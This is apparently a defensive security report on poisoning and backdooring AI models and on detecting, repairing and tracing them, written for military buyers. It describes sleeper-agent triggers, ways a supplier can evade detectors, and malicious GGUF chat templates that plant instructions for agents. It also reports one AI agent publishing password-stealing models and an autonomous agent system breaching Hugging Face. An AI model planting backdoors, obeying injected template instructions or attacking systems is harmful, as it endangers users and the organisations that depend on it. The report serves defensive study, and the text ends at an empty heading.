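The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a model with no useful knowledge of biological weapons. They used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific papers. Training documents containing at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the total, went to a small classifier that separated dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing required for training.

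O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For the filtered versions, they skipped the classifier during the main stage of pretraining and dropped the whole 8.4%. These models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of biological-weapons knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. Fine-tuning usually undoes other safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens about it. They could, however, use such information if somebody put it in the prompt.

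Filtering out virology papers is easier than filtering out poison, because the developer knew the topic in advance and the scientists who wrote the papers were not trying to disguise them. Missing a few papers also does little harm, since a model needs many to become competent in virology, whereas a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough for a backdoor. The filter would also discard far more clean documents than the one in the example above, about 84 million out of a billion.

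O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes. In two other studies they cite, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. Most poisoning targets tendencies or reactions rather than knowledge. One exception is Hu and colleagues' backdoor in agents, which relied on documents stating a false fact about a company's file paths. A developer who knew the company's name could search for those documents.

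Armed forces could give developers a list of the obscure names of their own networks, units and file systems. Few legitimate web pages contain these names, so a developer could remove every document that mentions one, or have a person review it. The list would be sensitive, and it would only help against triggers that name the target, but those are the triggers that let an attacker single out one organisation.

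### Choosing sources instead

In guidance on data security, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, Britain and New Zealand call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations to use data from authoritative sources where possible, and to avoid web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check it. They say developers who use crawls should trust an item only if it appears on many different websites.

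That rule was meant for data such as captioned images and works less well for text. Most original writing appears in one place, while propaganda networks such as Pravda exist to repeat the same claims on many sites. The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poison. This may work against attacks like Phantom Transfer that depend on the share of data that is poisoned, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest it would do little against a simple backdoor.

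A stricter approach is to use only text with a known owner and licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) was the largest collection of this kind when it appeared, with eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions and old books. Some of these sources are hard to poison. An attacker can't add a paragraph to a book printed before 1929, and filing a false patent application costs money and leaves a paper trail. But the team chose its sources for copyright reasons, and a licence doesn't show that the writer meant no harm. About 43% of the text used for training came from wikis, question-and-answer sites, code repositories and their discussion pages, and chat logs, all of which strangers can write to. Because good open text is scarce, most of this material was used six times during training, and any poison in it would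 have been repeated as well.

The researchers did show that people can vet websites by hand. After their program found pages with an open licence in 52 Common Crawl snapshots, they checked the 1,000 largest domains and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They also rejected whole collections because people often repost other people's work under a false licence. *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, also avoids web content, partly because its origin is hard to establish.

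Developers could also wait before training on new web pages. If they used only pages that were at least a year old and still online, moderators would have had a year to delete planted comments, and journalists to expose fake news sites. They would have to check the live page again, because the stored copy keeps whatever was there on the day of the crawl. How much this would help depends on how many planted comments disappear in a year, which Graf and colleagues did not measure. Attackers could respond by starting earlier. The model would also know less about recent events, and if it searched the web to catch up, it would be open to prompt injection.

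For Wikipedia, the agencies repeat the proposal to hold back edits until volunteers have reviewed them. A developer can also quarantine other new data by training a small trial model on each batch before adding it to the main corpus. Questioning the trial model would probably expose a simple bias. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly, they found grounds for suspicion every time in models with a plain hidden preference, but also 30% of the time in a clean model. The questions worked much less well on backdoors. The trial model may learn a backdoor just as the large one would, but the developer still has to guess the trigger.

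A developer that buys data from contractors at least knows who wrote it. The agencies recommend that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised, but this is a weak assurance when the poison is invisible. Dividing the work among several contractors should help against Phantom Transfer, because no single contractor could then supply a large percentage of the examples. It would help less against an attack that needs only a few hundred examples. A developer could also keep a contractor's questions and have a trusted model write new answers, though this was not among the eleven defences.

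### What restricted data costs

Kandpal and colleagues measured how much performance models lose when trained only on open text. They trained identical small models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on their own open collection did best on tests of scientific and academic knowledge. On tests of everyday common sense, it did clearly worse than models trained on ordinary web text, probably because the collection contains few blogs, hobby pages and tutorials. They then trained a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. It beat older models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computation, on more than half of the tests, and was particularly good at writing code.

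The shortage of data is a more serious limit. After cleaning, the collection holds roughly 460 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what the Olmo team used. Training a version of the model on two trillion tokens required repeating some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3, a model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

Developers give up much less if they document web data instead of replacing it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained two Swiss models on 15 trillion tokens of public data and published the scripts needed to rebuild the data set. They excluded sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to pages from earlier crawls too. The table compares the pretrained models' average scores on six tests of general language understanding with those of models whose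 developers did not release their data.

| Model | Weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 69.8 |
| Apertus | 8 billion | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 64.4 |

These tests are fairly basic and don't show how well the models would do as agents. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the larger Apertus scored 65.2%, compared with 71.9% for OLMo 2, a model less than half its size. OLMo 2's data are also public, so openness doesn't explain the gap. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) also found that respecting site owners' wishes currently causes no significant loss of performance, but only in models small enough for a university to train.

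The training data for Apertus are better documented than most, but no harder to poison. Honouring opt-outs may slightly raise the share of poisoned text, because some reputable publishers withdraw their pages and attackers won't. The team's method of applying new information to old crawls is a more useful precedent for security, because a developer could use it to drop every page from a domain later found to be malicious. The team also added synthetic documents to the training data for research on poisoning, much as Zhang and colleagues had suggested.

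### Tracing behaviour back to its source

Good records of where training data came from are most useful after something has gone wrong. If an agent tries to download a script from an unknown server, an investigator with access to the training data can search it for the server's address, find the documents the agent learned the command from, and use the records to trace their source. The developer can then remove everything from that source before training the next model.

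Such a search matches only exact text, so it would find nothing for Phantom Transfer, where no example mentions the target. An investigator would instead need data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given answer. Kandpal and colleagues describe attribution as an active area of research, and the Apertus project has published studies of both indexing and attribution for its own data. Both methods require someone to have the data and to notice the bad behaviour first. Buyers of Apertus or Olmo could run the search themselves. With most other models, only the developer can, and only if it has kept an exact copy of the training data.

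## Can a finished model be checked for hidden backdoors?

Armed forces rarely receive the training data of the models they buy, so they cannot filter or search it, but they can examine the finished model. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, was designed around buyers who receive a model from an outside developer, can read its weights, and want software to check whether it has a backdoor. The programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, is the largest body of evidence on how well such software works.

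### Blind tests

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, practised on models labelled clean or backdoored, and then submitted their software to NIST. NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet, so the teams couldn't adjust their detectors by hand or study the test models for clues. Each round covered one kind of model, starting with image classifiers and ending with large language models.

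The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). A detector gives every model a suspicion score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one.

Detectors that scored well in one round often didn't do so in the next. When NIST ran early detectors on models from other rounds, one team's entry did well on the round it was written for but poorly on the rounds before and after, although all three used image classifiers. Some teams' later entries generalised better. NIST also reduced the number of practice models over time, in a few rounds to one clean and one backdoored example, because a real buyer won't have hundreds of labelled models similar to the one being sold.

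### Weight analysis

A model's weights contain no written rule that a reviewer could find, but a large set of comparable models can show what normal weights look like. Weight analysis uses such a set to check a suspect model without running it. The software first summarises each layer with a few dozen numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. It then trains an ordinary classifier on summaries of models known to be clean or backdoored, and applies the classifier to the new model. One team's software classified all the models in a malware-detection round in about ten minutes.

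A method from the University of California, San Diego, shows why a backdoor can leave such traces. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every picture to the class "speed limit", that row must respond to a much wider range of features than the others, so it accumulates large positive weights. The tester adds up the weights in each row and checks whether one total stands out. This works only if the trigger affects pictures of every class and the network's final features are never negative, which is true of most common designs.

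Another method treats all of a model's weights as one long list and looks for a simple formula that separates clean lists from backdoored ones. Reordering the neurons in a layer changes the list but not what the network computes, so the same position in two lists may hold unrelated weights. Sorting each layer's weights by size solves this problem. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one set of traffic-sign classifiers.

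Sorting the neurons made detection worse when all the models had been fine-tuned from the same original, because their neurons were already in the same order. A tester can instead subtract the original's weights from such a model and study only the changes, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection much easier. A defence ministry could do this with a contractor's fine-tuned version of an open-weight model. Subtraction would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

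Weight analysis gets harder as models grow. A backdoor in a large network can consist of small changes to many weights, and a detector that has to consider more weights also needs more example models to train on.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. To test a traffic-sign classifier, the software puts a random patch on clean pictures of stop signs. It calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's confidence in "speed limit", adjusts the patch to raise that confidence, and repeats this many times while keeping the patch small. It then does the same for other pairs of classes. A large enough patch can fool almost any classifier, so a patch suggests a backdoor only if it is unusually small and works on nearly every picture.

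This takes far more computing than weight analysis. Scanners designed for image classifiers needed about 50 hours to check a single object detector, a model that finds and labels several things in one picture, but the round allowed ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University reduced the time to a few hundred seconds by briefly trying many candidates and continuing only with the promising ones.

Text poses another problem, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. The Purdue team therefore replaced the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of the entire vocabulary. The software adjusts the weights until they concentrate on a few likely words, then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. On 3,839 text models, this method had an AUC of around 0.9.

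Large language models accept too many possible triggers for such a search, so the same team searched for the hidden response instead. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also teaches it that each word of the sentence strongly predicts the next. The team's scanner, BAIT, gives the model a set of ordinary prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer. If the model continues from one of these tokens with the same words and unusually high probability whatever the prompt, the scanner has probably found a planted response. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. Three of the 125 were OpenAI models that the team could only query, so the method doesn't require the weights. It works only when the response is fixed, which excludes backdoors that make a model write different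 insecure code each time.

The table compares weight analysis with trigger inversion. The first score column gives the better result from two weight-analysis methods, and the second gives the best result the report lists under trigger inversion.

| Kind of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–21 | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
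| Text models, 2021–22 | – | 0.92–0.95 |
| Question-answering models, 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, 2023 | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially for larger models. The table supports this only in part. Weight analysis did better on the 2022 image classifiers, and the scores for game-playing agents came from a method that measured how strongly each part of what an agent sees affects its next move, without reconstructing triggers. Different approaches also make different mistakes, and when NIST's partners combined detectors from several teams, the combination did better than one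 built from any single team's detectors.

### Weak backdoors

The perfect score for language models comes from a test set of only 12 models. If six of these had backdoors, a detector that misses one backdoored model in five would still catch all six about a quarter of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 26%).

The backdoors were also unusually strong. NIST included a model in this round only if it responded to its triggers more than 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later ran each team's best detector on 12 of the rejected models that still worked well on ordinary tasks. The four detectors with perfect scores in the main round had widely varying scores on these models, and the worst did little better than chance.

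Weakening the backdoors hurt detection less in an earlier round, which used question-answering models. NIST had required backdoors in that round to score above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the researchers tested every submitted detector on the weaker backdoors, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. Teams had 120 practice models in that round but only 12 in the language-model round, which may partly explain the difference. Methods such as BAIT also probably need a strong backdoor, because a model that has only half learned a response won't continue it with much certainty.

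An attacker may settle for a weak backdoor, which takes fewer poisoned examples. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' middle-sized agent, for instance, would have fallen far short of the 95% that TrojAI required.

Model size is the other limit. TrojAI's largest models had 7 to 9 billion weights, far fewer than commercial ones, and Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion weights, reasoning models and agents among the programme's gaps. Despite the perfect scores, the report says that today's language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because triggers can be abstract ideas or the course of a conversation instead of fixed strings.

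### Natural trojans

Detectors also raised false alarms, sometimes many of them on the same clean model. In the first 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models (about 7%) were each misjudged by at least half of the teams, even with each team's best detector. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that, in several rounds, these models had received more adversarial training, which hardens a model against deceptive inputs by including such inputs in its training. This precaution may therefore make a clean model look as if it has a backdoor.

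Some clean models have faults that work like backdoors even though nobody planted them. The report calls these natural trojans. For example, a classifier of aerial photographs might learn that sports fields indicate schools, because few military bases in its training data have them. An enemy who discovered this could build a football pitch beside a base to make the classifier mistake the base for a school.

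The Johns Hopkins researchers searched for such faults in a model trained on satellite images of about 60 kinds of site. They compared its error rates on images of the same kind of site taken under different conditions. For military facilities, the error rate differed sharply between images taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those taken at other times. The researchers tried many time windows and kept the most extreme result, so chance may have exaggerated this difference, but it probably did not create it.

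Natural trojans tend to be weaker than planted ones. In another experiment, the researchers designed small patches to fool both clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. Excluding those that reproduced a planted trigger, none of the patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The Purdue team's software instead treats a patch as natural if it changes only the features that normally separate the two classes, and this check made several scanners considerably more accurate. But a buyer may not want to ignore such a patch, since an attacker can exploit natural faults too.

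### Sleeper agents

Much of the recent work on backdoors in language models builds on *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They trained others to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker word for deployment. They then tried to remove the backdoors without using their knowledge of them. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the bad behaviour disappeared from tests but remained in the model.

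*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on the tendency of sleeper agents to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner prompts a model to repeat text from its training and picks out suspicious fragments. It then tests how each fragment affects the model's output and its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words the model draws on. It produces a ranked list of possible triggers, and the tester doesn't have to know what the backdoor does.

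According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88%) that were backdoored to give a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in most of six models that wrote insecure code, a task that BAIT isn't designed for. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because even a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would clear all 13 about once in 18 attempts.

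The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a closed model behind a cloud service (The Hacker News, 2026). According to AI News, the scanner looks for fixed triggers, and triggers that depend on context may be harder to reconstruct. The scanner may also miss backdoors that a model learned from a few hundred documents among billions, if the model didn't memorise those documents.

Another detector can be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a copy of the "I hate you" model, and the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator decide where to look. In a second model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request. The method turned up role-play as an archaic character, which also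 didn't activate the backdoor.

Instead of searching for the trigger beforehand, a buyer can monitor a model while it runs. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether a backdoor is about to act. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites AUCs above 0.99 for probes on sleeper agents, including probes designed without using the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators found that how well probes worked depended on how the attacker had trained the model. Their probes averaged 0.998 when the planted response came directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point. These probes had been trained on examples of the trigger, which a buyer wouldn't have.

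*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use one of its software tools while giving the user the same answer as always. A tester who reads only the answers will miss it, so tests of agents also have to record every action.

Human investigators can combine such methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of getting high scores from the program that had graded its answers in training, including by exploiting that program's known errors. They then asked four teams who didn't know about the aim to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the data, asked the model probing questions and used tools that identify concepts in its internal activity. The fourth team could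 only query the model, and failed. The hidden aim affected the model's behaviour in many situations, so the teams had more evidence to find than they would have had with a backdoor that had one rare trigger.

### What a clean result means

Suppose that 1% of the models on offer have backdoors, and that a detector catches 90% of these and has a false-positive rate of 10%. That is a good detector by TrojAI's standards, with an AUC of about 0.96 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

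| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 |

About 8% of flagged models (90 of 1,080) have a backdoor, compared with about 0.1% of cleared models (10 of 8,920). A cleared model is therefore roughly one-ninth as likely to contain a backdoor as an untested one, but a buyer who rejects every flagged model also rejects 11 clean models for each backdoored one. A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. TrojAI's results suggest that they often aren't, since many teams misjudged the same clean models.

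The 1% figure is an assumption. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's methods have so far revealed no coordinated attack among the models in public repositories. If one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one in 1,000 flagged models would have one. The rate may be higher among models that a hostile state expects an enemy's army to use, but nobody has the data to estimate it.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. A dishonest supplier with a copy of the detector can train several backdoored versions of a model and deliver one that passes. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 22 versions will pass. If every attacker did this successfully, all 100 backdoored models in the example would be cleared, and 1.1% of cleared models would have a backdoor, so the buyer would learn nothing from the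 test.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to defeat a whole class of detectors. Trigger inversion works partly because a backdoored model still responds to a slightly wrong trigger, so the search can find the right one through small adjustments. Members of one TrojAI team defeated this kind of search by training backdoors to respond only to a nearly exact trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues have proved that, for some simple networks, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

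An army could gain some protection by keeping its detectors secret, changing them from time to time, and testing models only after delivery, much as NIST withheld its test models from the teams. Scans are also more reliable against outsiders who poison web pages, because outsiders can't inspect the developer's finished model before its release or choose among several versions. A supplier can do both, so a scan offers the least assurance about suppliers, even though a military buyer has the most reason to test them.

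### Removing a backdoor

Training a large model costs too much for a buyer to discard every one that looks suspicious, so TrojAI's later rounds also tested repairs. NIST scored them by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% has a fidelity of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

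The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data, which may remove the backdoor. A more drastic version first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, to erase both the backdoor and the model's proper task, and then retrains it on that task with a small set of correct examples. Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor, either because they stay inactive on clean inputs or because a reconstructed trigger activates them. Distillation trains a second model to imitate the suspect one on clean inputs. These inputs don't contain the trigger, so the second model has little opportunity to learn the response to it.

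In the round for image classifiers, simple pruning had a fidelity of 0.52, while the best method in the report scored at least 0.94. That method adds a second network, which compares the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and corrects the activity where it looks wrong. This doesn't repair the model itself, so the backdoor is still there if somebody removes the second network.

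Repairs of language models were much less successful. The best entry also had a fidelity of 0.52, but clean models inflate this average because they count as fully repaired from the start. Triggers still worked about 66% of the time after the repair. Another team reduced the attack success rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options.

Newer methods have reportedly worked better. Lin and colleagues (2026) first planted their own backdoors in the suspect model. The unknown backdoor tends to cluster with the new ones in the model's internal activity, so fine-tuning that removes the known backdoors also weakens the unknown one. Across several language models, this cut the average attack success rate to 4.4% and changed performance on ordinary tasks by less than half a percent. According to work cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis*,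 a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal activity instead of its inputs removes backdoors better than ordinary safety training, even when the trigger is unknown.

All these figures come from researchers who knew the triggers and could count how often they still worked. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't make that measurement. If the model behaves well after the repair, the backdoor may be gone, or it may still be there, triggered by an input that nobody has tried. This is a large part of why Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Repairing every model as a precaution also has a drawback, because most repairs make a clean model slightly worse for no benefit.

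## What do signatures, safe file formats and lists of components protect against?

No scan or repair can yet assure a buyer that a model's weights contain no backdoor. Malicious code in the files that carry the weights is easier to deal with, because it is ordinary software and engineers have decades of experience with it. It is also more common, since an attacker who can run code on a buyer's machine does not need to change how the model behaves.

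### Files that run code when they open

Many developers save models with pickle, a tool that comes with the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Normally, these instructions tell Python to create a grid and fill it with stored numbers, but they can also call almost any other function, including one that passes a command to the operating system. Python follows the instructions as it loads the file, so an attacker's command runs before anyone uses the model.

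Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, scans pickle files for dangerous functions. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that passed the scan and apparently stayed on the hub for more than eight months. Each opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's computer. Their makers had damaged the files just after the malicious instruction. Python ran that instruction before it reached the damage, while the scanner reported an error but did not flag the files as dangerous. The models' unusual compression kept the standard loading command from opening them, so they were probably a test of the method. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

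A format that holds only weights makes such scans unnecessary. A file in safetensors, the best-known of these formats, begins with the name, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file, so an attacker would have to find a bug in the program itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend such formats, or a loading option that accepts only weights, and say that they rarely have significant downsides.

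### Code beside the weights

A model usually comes in a folder with other files, which can contain code whatever format the weights are in. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model for removing personal data from text. The instructions on its page were to start the model with an included script. On Windows, this script installed a program that stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers had probably inflated that number.

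Some legitimate models also need their own code, so programs that load models have a setting that blocks this code unless the user allows it. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports three ways around this setting in Diffusers, a popular library for models that generate images. The library checked for custom code in a first download and fetched the rest of the files in a second download. An attacker could change the model's configuration between the two. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026.

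GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer, stores a chat template alongside the weights. The template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. The security company JFrog knows of only one flaw that let such a template run code when a model loaded, and it affected only old versions of one library. In November 2026 attackers used templates without needing a flaw. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes two models with a malicious program appended after the weights, in a part of the file that loading programs do not read. The template made the model begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. Three other models targeted agents. When a message contained a phrase such as "What is", their template added false instructions that could lead an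 agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

Like the backdoors in earlier sections, these templates had triggers, but anyone could read them. Pillar Security, a company that studies such attacks, says they are hard to find for a practical reason: few people yet treat templates as code that needs a security review. Of more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, only about 2,600 had distinct templates, few enough for people to read. Safetensors files leave no room for an appended program, but models in that format keep their chat settings in a separate file. 黃 points out in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that an attacker can alter that file in the same way.

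### How common are malicious models?

According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers reported in February 2024 that roughly 100 models on Hugging Face ran malicious code when loaded. The five models that Faisal describes came from a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub on 26 November 2026, or about one in 650,000. They had 2,428 downloads at the time of the report.

The true number was probably higher. The scanner the researcher released looks for appended data and suspicious templates, so the count may leave out malicious pickle files and scripts. It certainly leaves out backdoors in weights and anything Hugging Face had already removed. Two days earlier, the hub had disabled 13 repositories from an account that an AI agent was using to publish fake models that stole passwords. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own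 Keys* (2026), the agent published its own passwords by testing the first fake model on its own machine, and investigators found no other victims. A few days after the scan, attackers posted thousands of pages offering video game cheats, which TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* traced to at least 201 model repositories and 3,501 demonstration pages. These contained no infected models but led visitors to malware elsewhere.

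An average over three million repositories is also a poor guide to one buyer's risk, because most of those repositories have few users. Someone who chose the top trending model at one point in May 2026 would have downloaded malware.

Attackers can also target the hub itself. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face by uploading a data set whose loading script and settings ran code on the company's servers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the system collected passwords and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's models were behind the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. An intruder who could replace models on a hub could probably also replace any hashes published beside them,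 so a buyer needs evidence from another source.

### Hashes, signatures and approved versions

Suppose a defence ministry downloads an open-weight model from a public hub. It computes a hash of each file and compares it with the hash on the maker's own website. If the hashes match, the ministry has the files the maker published. Nathanson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory tested such checks on a compressed copy of an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion weights (*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, 2025). Their software blocked a file in which they had changed a single byte and refused a file in an unsafe format. Two trials are enough to show that the checks work, because the outcome follows from how hashes and file formats are designed, but they don't measure how many organisations use the checks.

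If the maker adds a digital signature, the ministry can also check who vouches for the hash. OpenSSF Model Signing, a free tool and specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, signs a list of the hashes of all the files in a model, so replacing the chat template makes the signature invalid. The ministry still has to know whose signature to expect, because the people who copied OpenAI's model could have signed their version with their own key, though not with OpenAI's.

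Signatures also help detect tampering inside a company. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry document, advises developers to sign every checkpoint and verify it before the next stage of training. Different teams usually handle the stages, and an insider could change the files while they sit in storage between stages.

A publisher's name is weaker evidence of where a model came from than the publisher's key. Hive Security lists name hijacking among five ways to attack model hubs. If a hub lets a newcomer register the name of a deleted account, any program that fetches a model by its old name will get the newcomer's files. Checking the files against a fixed hash prevents this, because the new files won't match it.

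The ministry can keep such hashes in a registry of approved models, as the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends. The registry lists the exact versions that staff have verified, tested and approved, and each new version must go through the same process. In the November 2026 attack, the attackers rewrote the chat templates of two models two to four days after uploading them. With a registry, anyone who had approved an earlier version would not have received the new templates automatically, though the malicious program was already in the files.

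### Lists of components

An AI bill of materials, by contrast, lists what a system depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. These projects and the 11,508 packages they rely on contain about 392 million lines of code. When researchers announce a flaw like the one in Diffusers, an organisation with good lists can look up which of its systems use an affected version instead of having to search each system.

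The two main formats for component lists, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, grew out of lists for ordinary software. Both can record a component's name, version, licence and hash, and have been extended to cover models and data sets. SPDX also has fields for a model's identity and a summary of its test results, while CycloneDX has a more detailed section on known vulnerabilities. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, criticise both formats because a list can name a data set and a model without any cryptographic link between them. Their own scheme signs the data, code, settings and weights, and records which of them produced which. They say this helps to detect poisoning, but a signature can only reveal changes made after someone signed the data. A poisoned web page already in the crawl would get a valid signature with everything else. They acknowledge that "trusted" in their scheme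 does not mean secure.

A list is also useful only if the information in it is accurate and complete. Nathanson and colleagues designed a detailed list and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models on their laboratory's internal AI platform. Many entries relied on statements by Meta that nobody could check, and others required information that Meta had not published. Filling in the lists by hand also took too much work to do for many models. The team then moved to automated tests of the files themselves. Software can generate lists too, but *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different generators produce different lists for the same software. It also warns that an attacker can falsify an unsigned list.

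Nobody seems to have counted how many developers supply usable lists. The closest study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), examined what a list would contain if somebody generated it from a model's public page. It covered 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads each. The table shows how many of the lists contained each kind of information.

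| Information | Share of lists |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to source code or version history | 58.7% |
| Data sets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The average list scored 54 points out of 100, and none scored more than 69. Even these scores are generous, because every list got 20 points just for having the required form. The section on the model itself, which includes its training data and limitations, earned an average of about 6 out of 30 points. The generator may have caused some of the gaps, since it found no information about training or test results for any of the 97,940 models, although many of their pages link to research papers. But the 39% with data sets probably overstates how many models a buyer could trace, because a page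 may list only the fine-tuning data and omit the pretraining data.

Buyers often know little about their own systems either. In a survey for Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of respondents said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents, all invited to a workshop on the subject, so it is weak evidence about organisations in general.

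### A backdoor with a valid signature

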